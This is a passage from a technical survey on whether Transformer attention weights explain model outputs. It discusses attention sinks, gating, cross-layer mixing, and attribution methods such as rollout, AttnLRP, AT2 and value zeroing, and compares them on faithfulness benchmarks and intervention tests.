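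Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink. It replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1, so the head can give every position a weight of zero. Experiments by Gu and colleagues support the same explanation. They trained language models of up to a billion parameters with a sigmoid function, which computes each weight separately, and no sinks appeared.

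The task is artificial, although the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does something similar. In a Backpack, the contextualization weights of each sense must also sum to 1, so the model might put weight on words whose sense vectors have little effect. This is a conjecture, because these studies examined only Transformers.

### How a sink can matter without adding anything

A sink takes its weight from other positions, and this can matter a great deal even if the sink's own contribution is close to zero. Let $a_{is}$ be the weight on the sink, $v_s$ its value vector, and $\bar v$ the average of the other value vectors, weighted by how the remaining attention is divided among them. The head's output is then

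$$r_i=a_{is}\,v_s+(1-a_{is})\,\bar v$$

If the sink's value vector $v_s$ is close to zero, the output is about $(1-a_{is})\,\bar v$, so the weight on the sink sets the scale of the other tokens' combined contribution. Raising that weight from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the head's output, although the two values would look almost identical in a plot.

The formula also explains why two ways of removing a sink can have very different effects. Setting its value vector to zero changes almost nothing. Preventing the head from attending to the sink moves its weight to the other positions. If the sink had a weight of 0.98, this makes the head's output 50 times as large.

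Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tested sinks in trained vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. When a sink had a very short value vector, setting that vector to zero had little effect on the model's final vectors. Removing attention to the sink was considerably more disruptive, and so was replacing its value vector with an ordinary one. A measure of contribution would correctly rank such a sink near the bottom, and an experiment that removed attention to it would correctly show that it is important.

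Losing attention sinks can severely damage a language model's predictions. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with 120 million parameters on sequences that always began with the same marker. When they removed the marker at test time, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91 to 0.05 per cent, and the model's prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Part of this damage may have come from the unfamiliar input, because every training sequence had included the marker. A model trained without the fixed marker formed sinks on whatever token came first and had a loss of 2.70. Sinks seem to matter less in other kinds of model. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites results that, in models that write a text over several rounds of revision, sinks move from round to round and blocking the strongest ones does little harm.

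Leaving the sink out of a plot can make a small contribution look large. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes sinks on language tags and punctuation in NLLB-200, a translation model, and recommends filtering them out before any analysis that uses attention weights. Filtering makes content words easier to compare. But suppose a head puts 0.99 of its weight on a sink and 0.008 on "keys". If we drop the sink and rescale the rest, "keys" receives 80 per cent, although the head adds almost nothing to the output.

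### Sinks that do pass something on

Some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. Fesser and colleagues found these mainly in the deeper layers of their vision transformers, where the sinks add nearly the same vector to many positions. Removing this vector clearly changed the model's final vectors. Replacing the sink's value vector with the one from another image changed them much less, so the shared vector seems largely the same for every image. In a plot of attention weights, these sinks look like those that pass on almost nothing.

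A similar restriction applies to the opening marker of a language model. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector contains no information about the rest of the text. Because its value vector is always the same, this sink can pass information to a later position only through the size of the weight. The word "the" played a comparable part in Chen and Kim's sentences, where its sense vectors were fixed and the weight on one of them helped to determine the verb.

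Zhu and colleagues then let the first token draw on the whole prompt in a single layer, without retraining the model. The first token received a smaller share of the attention, and later layers attended more to the prompt's content. In four models that process images and text, average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over step-by-step prompting alone. After this change, attention to the first token can carry information about the prompt, so the same weight would have to be interpreted differently.

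### Models built without sinks

Adding a gate is another way to let a head contribute almost nothing. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and improved perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. The gates added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra heads improved perplexity only to 5.95.

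According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), it is still unclear why gates have this effect on sinks. The effect may also depend on the type or size of the model. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce it in models with about one million parameters, although such small models are weak evidence about large ones. They also note that Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses such gates, but that its developers published benchmark scores rather than measurements of its sinks.

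Fesser and colleagues found that gates in a vision transformer reduced the number of sinks with very short value vectors from 0.25 per image to zero, but increased the number that passed on a shared vector from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate route for shared information lowered the second number to 0.53.

A gated model's attention weights aren't necessarily easier to interpret. The gate acts after the weighted average, so a position's contribution depends on its weight, its value vector and the gate. A head could put a weight of 0.9 on "keys" and still add almost nothing because its gate is nearly closed, and a plot of the weights would have no bright column at the first token to show this.

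### Mixing across layers

In deep layers, even an exact measure of what a position adds may not show which word the information came from. Suppose the input is "The keys to the cabinet by the door". In an early layer, attention copies the information that "keys" is plural into the position of "to". In a later layer, the last position puts a high weight on "to" and receives a long vector from it. The weight and the vector's length both suggest that "to" is the source, although the information came from "keys".

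Barbero and colleagues express this in terms of paths. Information can travel from position *i* to position *j* by staying where it is or moving to a later position in each layer. They proved an upper limit on how strongly the final vector at *j* can respond to a small change in the input at *i*:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\bar a^{(L)}\cdots\bar a^{(1)}$$

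Each path contributes the product of its steps. A step $\bar a$ combines the attention weights of all heads in that layer, plus a fixed amount if the information stays in place. *L* is the number of layers, and *C* is the largest Lipschitz constant of any layer. A 12-layer model has 4,368 paths between two words five positions apart, and a plot of one layer shows only one step of each. The limit treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out how the input affects them.

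Brunner and colleagues, who proved the null-space result, also found strong mixing between positions in BERT. Each position still largely kept the identity of its own word, so the word labels in an attention plot remain meaningful, even though much of the information at each position came from other positions.

Sinks also affect the amount of mixing, because a head that puts most of its weight on a sink moves little information between the other positions. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing, which stops the vectors at different positions from becoming too similar in deep models and long texts. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and recorded how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. This suggests that sinks limit mixing but doesn't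 prove it, because removing the marker may disturb the model in other ways. The test also doesn't measure how much of its own word each position keeps.

Their account predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts. In language models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token sequences and became much more common with longer ones. The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, but the evidence for this is mixed. The Llama 3.1 models fit the prediction, but of the five model families that Gu and colleagues compared using their looser threshold, only Pythia did.

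A head computes $f(x_j)$ from a vector that earlier layers have already mixed with information from other words, and adjusting for length does not correct for this. Tracing a contribution back to a word in a Transformer therefore requires following it through all of those layers. In a Backpack, this problem arises only in the Transformer that sets the weights.

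## Which measures can replace the raw weight, and how good are they?

In a Backpack, a sense's exact contribution to a word's logit is its contextualization weight multiplied by the score its sense vector gives that word. Deep Transformers have no equally simple replacement for the raw weight. Researchers have combined attention weights with gradients, value vectors, paths through the layers and the results of deleting words, and several of these measures beat a plain average of the weights on at least one test. But the best measure differs across tests from 2025 and 2026, and in one of them the raw attention of a model's last layer did about as well as the other measures tested.

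### Saliency in a Backpack

Chen and Kim proposed a replacement alongside their warning about raw weights. A ranking by raw weight tends to put the word just before the prediction first, because the model weights that word so heavily. Their *saliency* score multiplies the weight on sense $\ell$ of the word at position *j* by the logit that this sense gives to a target word *y*. *Contrastive saliency* subtracts the same quantity for a rival word *z*:

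$$s_{j\ell}(y)=\alpha_{\ell ij}\,\big(E^{\top}C(x_j)_\ell\big)_y,\qquad s'_{j\ell}(y,z)=s_{j\ell}(y)-s_{j\ell}(z)$$

The saliency scores for all words and senses add up to the logit of *y*, and the contrastive scores add up to the margin between *y* and *z*. The table shows an example with invented numbers for three senses after "the author laughs and".

| Sense | Weight | Logit for "smiles" | Logit for "smile" | Saliency for "smiles" | Saliency for "smile" | Contrastive saliency |
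|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense 3 of "and" | 0.80 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.20 | 3.28 | −0.08 |
| Sense 5 of "the" | 0.20 | −1.0 | −6.0 | −0.20 | −1.20 | +1.00 |
| Sense 2 of "author" | 0.10 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| **Total** | | | | **3.30** | **2.18** | **+1.12** |

The raw weight and plain saliency both rank "and" first, because "and" makes either verb likely. Contrastive saliency ranks "the" first. Sense 5 of "the" lowers the score of "smiles" a little but lowers the score of "smile" much more, so it supplies most of the margin between the two.

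Chen and Kim found the same difference in the real model. After "The nurse came into the room. When", plain saliency tended to highlight the preceding word, while the contrast between "she" and "he" highlighted "nurse". They also suggest summing contrastive scores over many sentence pairs to find the senses that carry a distinction in general. In a Backpack with 64 senses per word, they traced gender bias to sense 44, which has the same role as sense 10 in the 16-sense model.

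For verbs, sense 5 of "the" stood out. In "the authors laugh and smile", the senses of "the" had the largest contrastive saliency, although "authors" is the word that requires a plural verb.

Chen and Kim's text calls "smile" singular and "smiles" plural, but for verbs it is the other way round. Sense 5 lowers the scores of plural verbs, so it favours "smiles" in both sentences, because its vector is fixed and the weights cannot be negative. In the plural sentence, its large score therefore counts against the correct verb, "smile". The model can still signal a plural by giving sense 5 less weight. If the weight in the table fell from 0.20 to 0.08, sense 5 would favour "smiles" by 0.40 instead of 1.00, so "smile" would gain 0.60 relative to "smiles".

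To test the finding, Chen and Kim multiplied the vector of sense 5 by factors from −0.5 to 2. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 removes the sense, and a negative factor reverses it. As expected, the model predicted singular verbs at higher factors and plural ones at lower factors. In the invented example, a factor of −0.5 changes the contribution from +1.00 to −0.50, which lowers the margin from +1.12 to −0.38 and changes the verb to "smile".

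The effect was strong in short coordination sentences and also present in longer ones. Scaling the other senses of "the" had weaker effects. Scaling sense 10 of "and" had a strong effect, while scaling the senses of the subject produced only very weak trends. This agrees with the weight transfers, in which the words around the subject accounted for much of the effect.

The score still leaves out how the weights were produced. In the table, "author" receives only +0.20, even if it is the reason "the" has a weight of 0.20 instead of 0.08. Explaining that requires analyzing the Transformer that sets the weights, so the measure has to work for deep Transformers.

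### A Transformer simple enough for exact formulas

When a model has only one attention layer, one can derive how far the raw weight departs from other measures of importance. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) studied such a model, a classifier whose attention heads all read the text from a special token at the start. The classifier averages the heads' outputs and labels the text positive if the result is above zero. For this model, they derived explicit formulas for gradient-based explanations and for LIME, which works by deleting random words.

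Take one head, and let $g_j$ be the output it would give with all its weight on position *j*. Its actual output is $m=\sum_j\alpha_jg_j$. Differentiating with respect to the vector $e_j$ that enters the layer at position *j* gives

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial e_j}=\alpha_j\Big[W_V^{\top}u+\frac{g_j-m}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_K^{\top}q\Big]$$

where *q* is the query of the special token, *u* holds the output layer's coefficients for this head, and $W_V$ and $W_K$ produce the values and keys. The first term in the brackets describes how a change in the word alters what the head passes on. The second describes how the same change alters the word's own weight, which raises the output only if $g_j$ is above the current average. The raw weight $\alpha_j$ multiplies both terms, but it omits everything in the brackets, including the sign.

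Deletion gives yet another answer. If we delete word *j* and the softmax shares its weight among the others, the output changes by

$$\frac{\alpha_j\,(m-g_j)}{1-\alpha_j}$$

provided that the other words keep their positions. Suppose a word has half the weight and a $g_j$ of 2, and the output is also 2. Its contribution is 1, half of the total, but deleting it changes nothing, because the remaining words also average 2. Contribution and the effect of deletion are therefore different quantities even in this small model, so no single replacement for the raw weight can match both.

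Lopardo and colleagues applied seven measures to a sentiment classifier's prediction for the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". All seven gave "questionable" a high importance, but the average and the maximum of the attention weights ranked "popular" even higher, unlike the other five. Only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed that "questionable" made the text more negative. The researchers conclude that gradients and deleting words are more informative than the weights alone, though the paper's formulas cover only one layer.

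### Following attention through the layers

In 2020 Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed two ways to use attention weights to trace a word's influence through all the layers of a Transformer. *Attention rollout* averages the heads in each layer, then gives half of the total weight to the position itself, because each layer adds its result to the vector already there. Multiplying the resulting matrices for all *L* layers gives every input word a share of the final vector:

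$$\tilde A=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)},\qquad \hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\big(A^{(l)}+I\big)$$

*Attention flow* treats the same adjusted weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from each input word to the output.

Suppose that in layer 1, "to" puts a weight of 0.8 on "keys" and 0.2 on itself, and the last word attends only to itself. In layer 2, the last word puts 0.9 on "to" and 0.1 on itself.

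| Input word | Raw weight in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| to | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| last word | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

After the adjustment, the two steps on the path from "keys" to the output have weights of 0.40 and 0.45. Rollout multiplies them, whereas flow takes the smaller one. Both methods recover the influence of "keys", which is completely absent from the layer 2 weights.

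Both methods treat a weight as the share of information that a position passes on. This ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, so an attention sink that adds almost nothing would still receive a large share. The equal split between attention and the existing vector is also only a convention. Lopardo and colleagues cite a proof that attention flows, unlike raw weights, are Shapley values, at least within a layer. In game theory, Shapley values divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. Here the payoff is the flow itself, so the proof doesn't establish that the flow reflects the model's prediction.

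Rollout also tends to spread importance over many words. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because rollout adds up every path, including many weak ones. They propose a score, MACS, that keeps only strong, direct links. For each layer, MACS takes the highest weight that any head puts on an input word from the current position, multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.2. It then multiplies the results for all layers together. The added 0.2 keeps a word's score from falling to zero when one layer gives it no attention. MACS gives a high score only to words that some head attends to directly in most layers, so it could miss information that travels through an intermediate word, as in the example with "keys".

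### Adding gradients, values and relevance

Gradient-weighted attention, which Hila Chefer and colleagues developed in 2021, multiplies each weight by the slope of the output with respect to that weight. For a deep Transformer, this slope is the local version of $g_j$. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, build their method, Grad-ELLM, on the same product:

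$$H_j=\max\Big(0,\ a_j\sum_c w_c\,v_{jc}\Big)$$

Here $v_{jc}$ is entry *c* of the value vector, and $w_c$ is the slope of the target word's logit with respect to entry *c* of the attention output. For example, a weight of 0.3 on the value vector (2, −1), with slopes of 0.5 and 0.4, gives 0.3 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.18. This measure accounts for the length and direction of the value vector and the effect of later layers, but the slopes are accurate only for small changes. Setting negative results to zero also hides the words that count against the output. In practice, Huang and Chan replace the softmax weight $a_j$ with the attention score rescaled to between 0 and 1, which makes the result less concentrated on a few words but means the product no longer measures what the head added.

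In 2023, Hosein Mohebbi and colleagues introduced *value zeroing*, which does not use slopes. It sets one word's value vector to zero in a layer, keeps the attention weights, and measures how far the layer's output vectors move. The result therefore reflects both the value vector and the non-linear steps within the layer. The method relies on a vector of zeros being a neutral stand-in for missing information, which it may not be. A sink with a very short value vector will score close to zero, even if blocking attention to it would disrupt the head. Value zeroing is also slow because it needs many runs of the model. Huang and Chan measured 45 seconds per film review with Llama 3.1 8B, versus 0.3 seconds for reading the attention weights.

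*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with the logit to be explained and passes it back through the network as relevance, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 1 and two inputs contributed 1.5 and 0.5 to its value of 2, those inputs receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Attention complicates this because it multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP, a 2024 version by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues, splits the relevance equally between the weight and the value vector. It then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. A word can therefore receive credit for directing attention, which Chen and Kim's saliency leaves out. However, the equal split is a choice, and the softmax rule is a linear approximation.

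### Learning which heads to rely on

Averaging over heads gives a head that copies an answer from the text the same influence as one that mostly attends to a sink. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn a coefficient for each head instead. Their method, AT2, scores a source *s*, which can be a word or a sentence in the prompt, as

$$\tau_s=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,\bar a_{lh}(s)$$

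where $\bar a_{lh}(s)$ is the total attention that head *h* in layer *l* gives to the source, averaged over the words of the response, and $\theta_{lh}$ is the head's coefficient. Suppose one head has a coefficient of 2 and another has 0.1. A word with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 in these heads scores 0.29, while a word with weights of 0.5 and 0.05 scores about 1.0. A plain average would put them in the opposite order, at 0.50 and 0.28.

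To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues blocked all attention to a random half of the sources and measured how probable the original response still was. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 runs of the model in total. They then chose the coefficients whose predictions correlated best with the measured effects. After this training, scoring a new response takes less than half as long as one run of the model.

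They tested the scores in two ways. First, they removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the probability of the response fell. Second, they removed random sets of sources and compared the actual ranking of the effects with the ranking the scores predicted. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised texts or answered questions about them, with 400 examples from each dataset. For a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, the sources also included the reasoning it wrote before its answer.

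AT2 consistently outperformed averaged attention and gradients. It performed about as well as a much slower method that fits a new linear model to each response using at least 32 deletions. AT2 worked well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions did almost as well as coefficients trained on the task itself, so the useful heads seem to be mostly the same across these tasks.

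Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 scores to shorten prompts in HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant to the question. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the models' answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention did.

AT2 uses only raw attention weights, so those weights contain information about which words matter. But a reader cannot see that information in a plot without the coefficients, which took thousands of deletions to learn. Each head also has a single coefficient, whichever value vectors it reads, so the score is reliable only if a head is about equally useful from one text to the next. Training and testing both removed sources by blocking attention, so the results apply most directly to that kind of removal.

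### Finding a hidden password

Researchers rarely know which words a model used, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, 2025) built prompts for which they argue they do know. They hid a made-up password in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for it at the end. When the model answered correctly, they measured the *hit ratio*, the share of the total importance that a method gave to the instructions, the password sentence and the question. They tested seven existing methods, and ran all but rollout on three language models. The table shows some of the results and the approximate number of tokens in each prompt.

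| Method | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 | Mistral 7B, 1,000 | Mistral 7B, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.5% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 15.4% |

TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by leaving out groups of words. AtMan suppresses attention to one word at a time and records the effect on the output. ABO is Zhang and colleagues' own method. Every existing method gave most of the importance to irrelevant text, especially function words and punctuation. Zhang and colleagues also describe a steep collapse as prompts grow longer.

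The collapse partly results from how the hit ratio works. In the longest prompts, the relevant tokens make up only 0.7 per cent of the text, so tiny scores on thousands of other tokens add up to most of the total. In the short Mistral prompts, AT2 gave the relevant tokens 2.8 times the share of the total that they would get if every token scored equally. In the long prompts, the figure was 7.8 times, so by this standard AT2 separated relevant from irrelevant tokens better in the longer text.

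The scores performed better in a second experiment, which depended on their order rather than their total. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how accurate the answers were. These are the results for Qwen3 14B.

| Method | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0% |
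| Gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| AtMan | 80.9% | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| AT2 | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| ABO | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

With half the tokens removed, even the gradient norm was within about two points of ABO, although its hit ratios in the password test were several times lower than ABO's. The methods differed substantially only when 90 per cent or more of the prompt was removed.

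Also, the unrelated text may have some influence. A model can use punctuation as an attention sink, and positions after the password may hold information copied from it. Some of the importance that the hit ratio counts as misplaced could therefore be correct.

The test suits ABO particularly well. ABO adds an amount to each token's attention scores, the same in every head and layer, and searches for the amounts that make the answer most probable. A penalty keeps most of the amounts small, which favours the concentrated scores that do well on the hit ratio. ABO also identifies tokens that would produce the answer if they received more attention, and these may not be the tokens the model relied on in the original run.

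### Finding the answer in a text

Lan and colleagues used a similar task with real text. They gave 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0 to Llama 3.1 8B, each with a passage that contained the answer, and scored the methods in two ways. The first score measures how highly a method ranked the answer's words within the passage, with 1 as the maximum. The second measures faithfulness by comparing how well the model's output was preserved when the researchers hid the words ranked least important first and when they hid those ranked most important first.

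| Method | Ranking of the answer's words | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout was barely better than random at finding the answer, which supports the complaint that it blurs. MACS and AttnLRP did far better than the others, and their faithfulness scores were too close to tell which was better. MACS is therefore another method that gets good results from raw weights alone, by selecting among heads instead of averaging them. It also slowed the model less than AttnLRP did, by 23 per cent compared with 53 per cent.

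The ranking score is generous because Lan and colleagues took the best value from any step of the response. It also measures agreement with human judgments of which words are relevant, so it is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. As with ABO, the researchers who ran the test had designed one of the leading methods.

### Are the chosen words better than random ones?

Deleting words can damage a prediction simply because the remaining text is unnatural. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) allows for this by comparing the words an explanation picks with random words. It keeps the 20 per cent of a text's tokens that the explanation ranks highest, measures how much of the model's confidence in its answer remains, and repeats this with 50 random sets of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so guessing would score 50 per cent on average.

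They also vary how they remove the other 80 per cent of the text, either deleting it or replacing it with fragments of other examples. In their illustration, attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" in a positive film review. These two words beat 92 per cent of the random sets when the rest is deleted, but only 44 per cent when unrelated words replace it.

Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. They compared gradients with attention averaged over all heads and layers. Some of attention's win rates depended heavily on the removal method.

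| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results. They consider the evidence strong when the two agree, as they do for Qwen. When the two differ, the win rates serve as bounds, and the gap between them shows how uncertain the result is. Replacement has its own problems, since the borrowed fragments may push the model towards a different answer. Such large gaps were unusual. On the three tasks with short texts, the median gap for attention was 1.7 percentage points.

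In 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and explanation, the win rate under deletion was below 50 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty call this "anti-faithfulness" and warn that such explanations mislead users. But most of the 18 are close to 50 per cent, and only two fall below the stricter 40 per cent limit used in their charts. Fourteen of the 18 are gradient explanations. The plain average of the attention weights did better than gradients in this test, with average win rates of 64 and 55 per cent respectively. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2's baselines, they found averaged attention reliable for some models and poor for others, so their results conflict with this one less than they may seem to.

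Attention's win rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2, it ranged from 43 to 73 per cent across five prompts for the same short reviews. GPT-2 classified only 52 to 74 per cent of these reviews correctly, so some of the variation may come from explaining a model whose classifications were partly chance. In three models, the win rate barely correlated with how well an explanation matched the words people had marked as important, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithful and plausible explanations.

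### Correcting for the number of words kept

Huang and Chan found a different flaw in an existing pair of faithfulness scores. Both scores treat a word's importance, from 0 to 1, as a probability. One keeps each word with that probability and measures how well the model's output is preserved, while the other removes each word with that probability and measures how much the output changes. A method that assigns high importance to every word can therefore get better results simply because more words are kept or removed.

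On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept an expected 80 words, last-layer attention kept 17, and value zeroing kept 8. Their results for keeping words were 0.132, 0.052 and 0.032, so random scores appeared more than twice as faithful as attention. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power that makes their average equal to a chosen target, so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.04 average 0.34, and their square roots, 0.8 and 0.2, average 0.5. Huang and Chan repeat the test with targets from 5 to 95 per cent and combine the results.

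The table shows the corrected averages over five datasets for their largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Keeping important words | Removing important words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Value zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |

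Last-layer attention ranked first in the test that keeps words and a close second in the test that removes them. In the removal test, value zeroing was no better than random, and integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one, did slightly worse than random. Grad-ELLM's narrow lead is weak evidence in its favour, because Huang and Chan used the same scores to help choose how many layers it combines for each model and dataset.

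When Huang and Chan removed a word in the main test, the attention weights could change, so the removal could affect the output by redirecting attention as well as by taking away the word's content. They also ran a variant on smaller models, in which they froze the weights at their original values. Attention did less well there, and several methods consistently beat it. Huang and Chan take this as a sign that some words receive attention without having a large effect through their content.

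Even with the corrected scores, the methods generally beat random scores on the smaller models only when they kept or removed more than half the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed that much context to do the tasks or whether the methods had put the most important words in the wrong order. Most users look only at the few words at the top of a ranking, where the methods did little better than chance in this test.

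The top method depended on the model. When Huang and Chan deleted words from the top of each method's ranking and counted how often the answer changed, value zeroing came first with Llama 3.1 8B and last-layer attention with Mistral 7B.

Rankings from different studies are hard to combine because the studies share few methods. AtMan was almost as good as AT2 at finding a hidden password, but far less faithful than AttnLRP in the test on SQuAD. These results don't establish that AttnLRP would beat AT2, because the two tests used different models and measured different things. None of the five test suites compared AT2, AttnLRP and value zeroing with one another.

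## How can a reading of the weights be tested by intervention?

To test whether a weight profile explains an output, we have to change the model or its input, and the right change depends on the claim being tested. Suppose that at the last word of "The keys to the cabinet", a head puts most of its weight on "keys", and the model continues with "are". The table lists four ways to intervene.

| Intervention | What stays fixed | Question |
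|---|---|---|
| Set the weight on "keys" to zero and rescale the other weights | The words and the value vectors | Does the output depend on this head reading from this position? |
| Remove or replace the word "keys" | The rest of the text | Does the output depend on the word, by any route? |
| Copy in the weights from another run | The value vectors | Does it matter where the head reads from? |
| Copy in the value vectors from another run | The weights | Does it matter what the head finds there? |

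Replacing the word is the broadest test. "Keys" can affect the output through this head, through other heads, and through later words whose vectors contain information from it. A large effect therefore shows that the model used the word, but not that it did so through this head.

Sometimes the important question is whether a model uses one of its inputs at all. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical report. Highlights on both would look sensible to a doctor, even if the model relied only on the word "cough" in the report. Replacing the X-ray with a neutral image would expose this, because the diagnosis would stay the same.

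### Erasing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran the first kind of test on text classifiers that predicted the topics of Yahoo Answers questions and the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. In the main version, the model builds one vector for each sentence, and a final attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors. Serrano and Smith set one sentence's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and recomputed the classification. Without rescaling, the average would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

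They compared erasing the highest weight with erasing another weight chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of texts in which each erasure changed the classification.

| Dataset | Only the highest | Only the random one | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| IMDb | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

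When only one of the two erasures changed the classification, it was the erasure of the highest weight about 3 to 9 times as often as that of the random weight. So the weights contain information about importance. But in at least 84 per cent of texts neither erasure changed the classification, which surprised Serrano and Smith because these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer. Even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two erasures often had nearly the same effect on the output probabilities.

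They then erased weights from highest to lowest until the classification changed. For comparison, they erased them in random order, in order of the gradient (how strongly the output responds to each weight), and in order of the gradient multiplied by the weight. An order that changes the classification after fewer erasures gives a smaller set of vectors on which the decision depends.

Erasing by weight usually changed the classification sooner than erasing at random. However, in every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, erasing by gradient was faster than erasing by weight in at least 1.6 times as many texts as it was slower. In several cases, at least half of the texts kept their classification until all or nearly all the weights were gone, even in models that attended to hundreds of separate words. Serrano and Smith had already excluded the texts whose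 classification never changed.

Redundant evidence can account for some of these late changes. Suppose ten sentences have equal weights, nine favour "sports" by 1 and one favours "politics" by 1. If we erase the sports sentences one at a time, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, "politics" wins only after all nine are gone. No single sentence matters much, even though the weights describe exactly what the layer used. But redundancy can't explain why erasing in gradient order required smaller sets in the same texts, and that difference is stronger evidence against ranking by weight than the late changes are.

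Classifications lasted longer in models that did more mixing before the attention layer. They lasted longest in models with a recurrent network that reads the whole text, changed sooner in models that mix only neighbouring words, and changed much sooner in models without any mixing. In the models without mixing, the weight order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer of classifiers, which used an older way of computing the scores. They also warn that a changed decision is too coarse a measure for a language model, where almost anything might change the next word.

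### A recent result in favour of the weights

The same method gave a more favourable result in *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026), which applied it to a model of irregular time series, such as the blood tests and vital signs of intensive care patients. For each variable, the model stores the latest value, the time since that measurement and the recent slope. It predicts a variable's next value by adding two corrections to its latest value. One comes from an attention layer over the latest values of the variables, and the other from an attention layer over their slopes.

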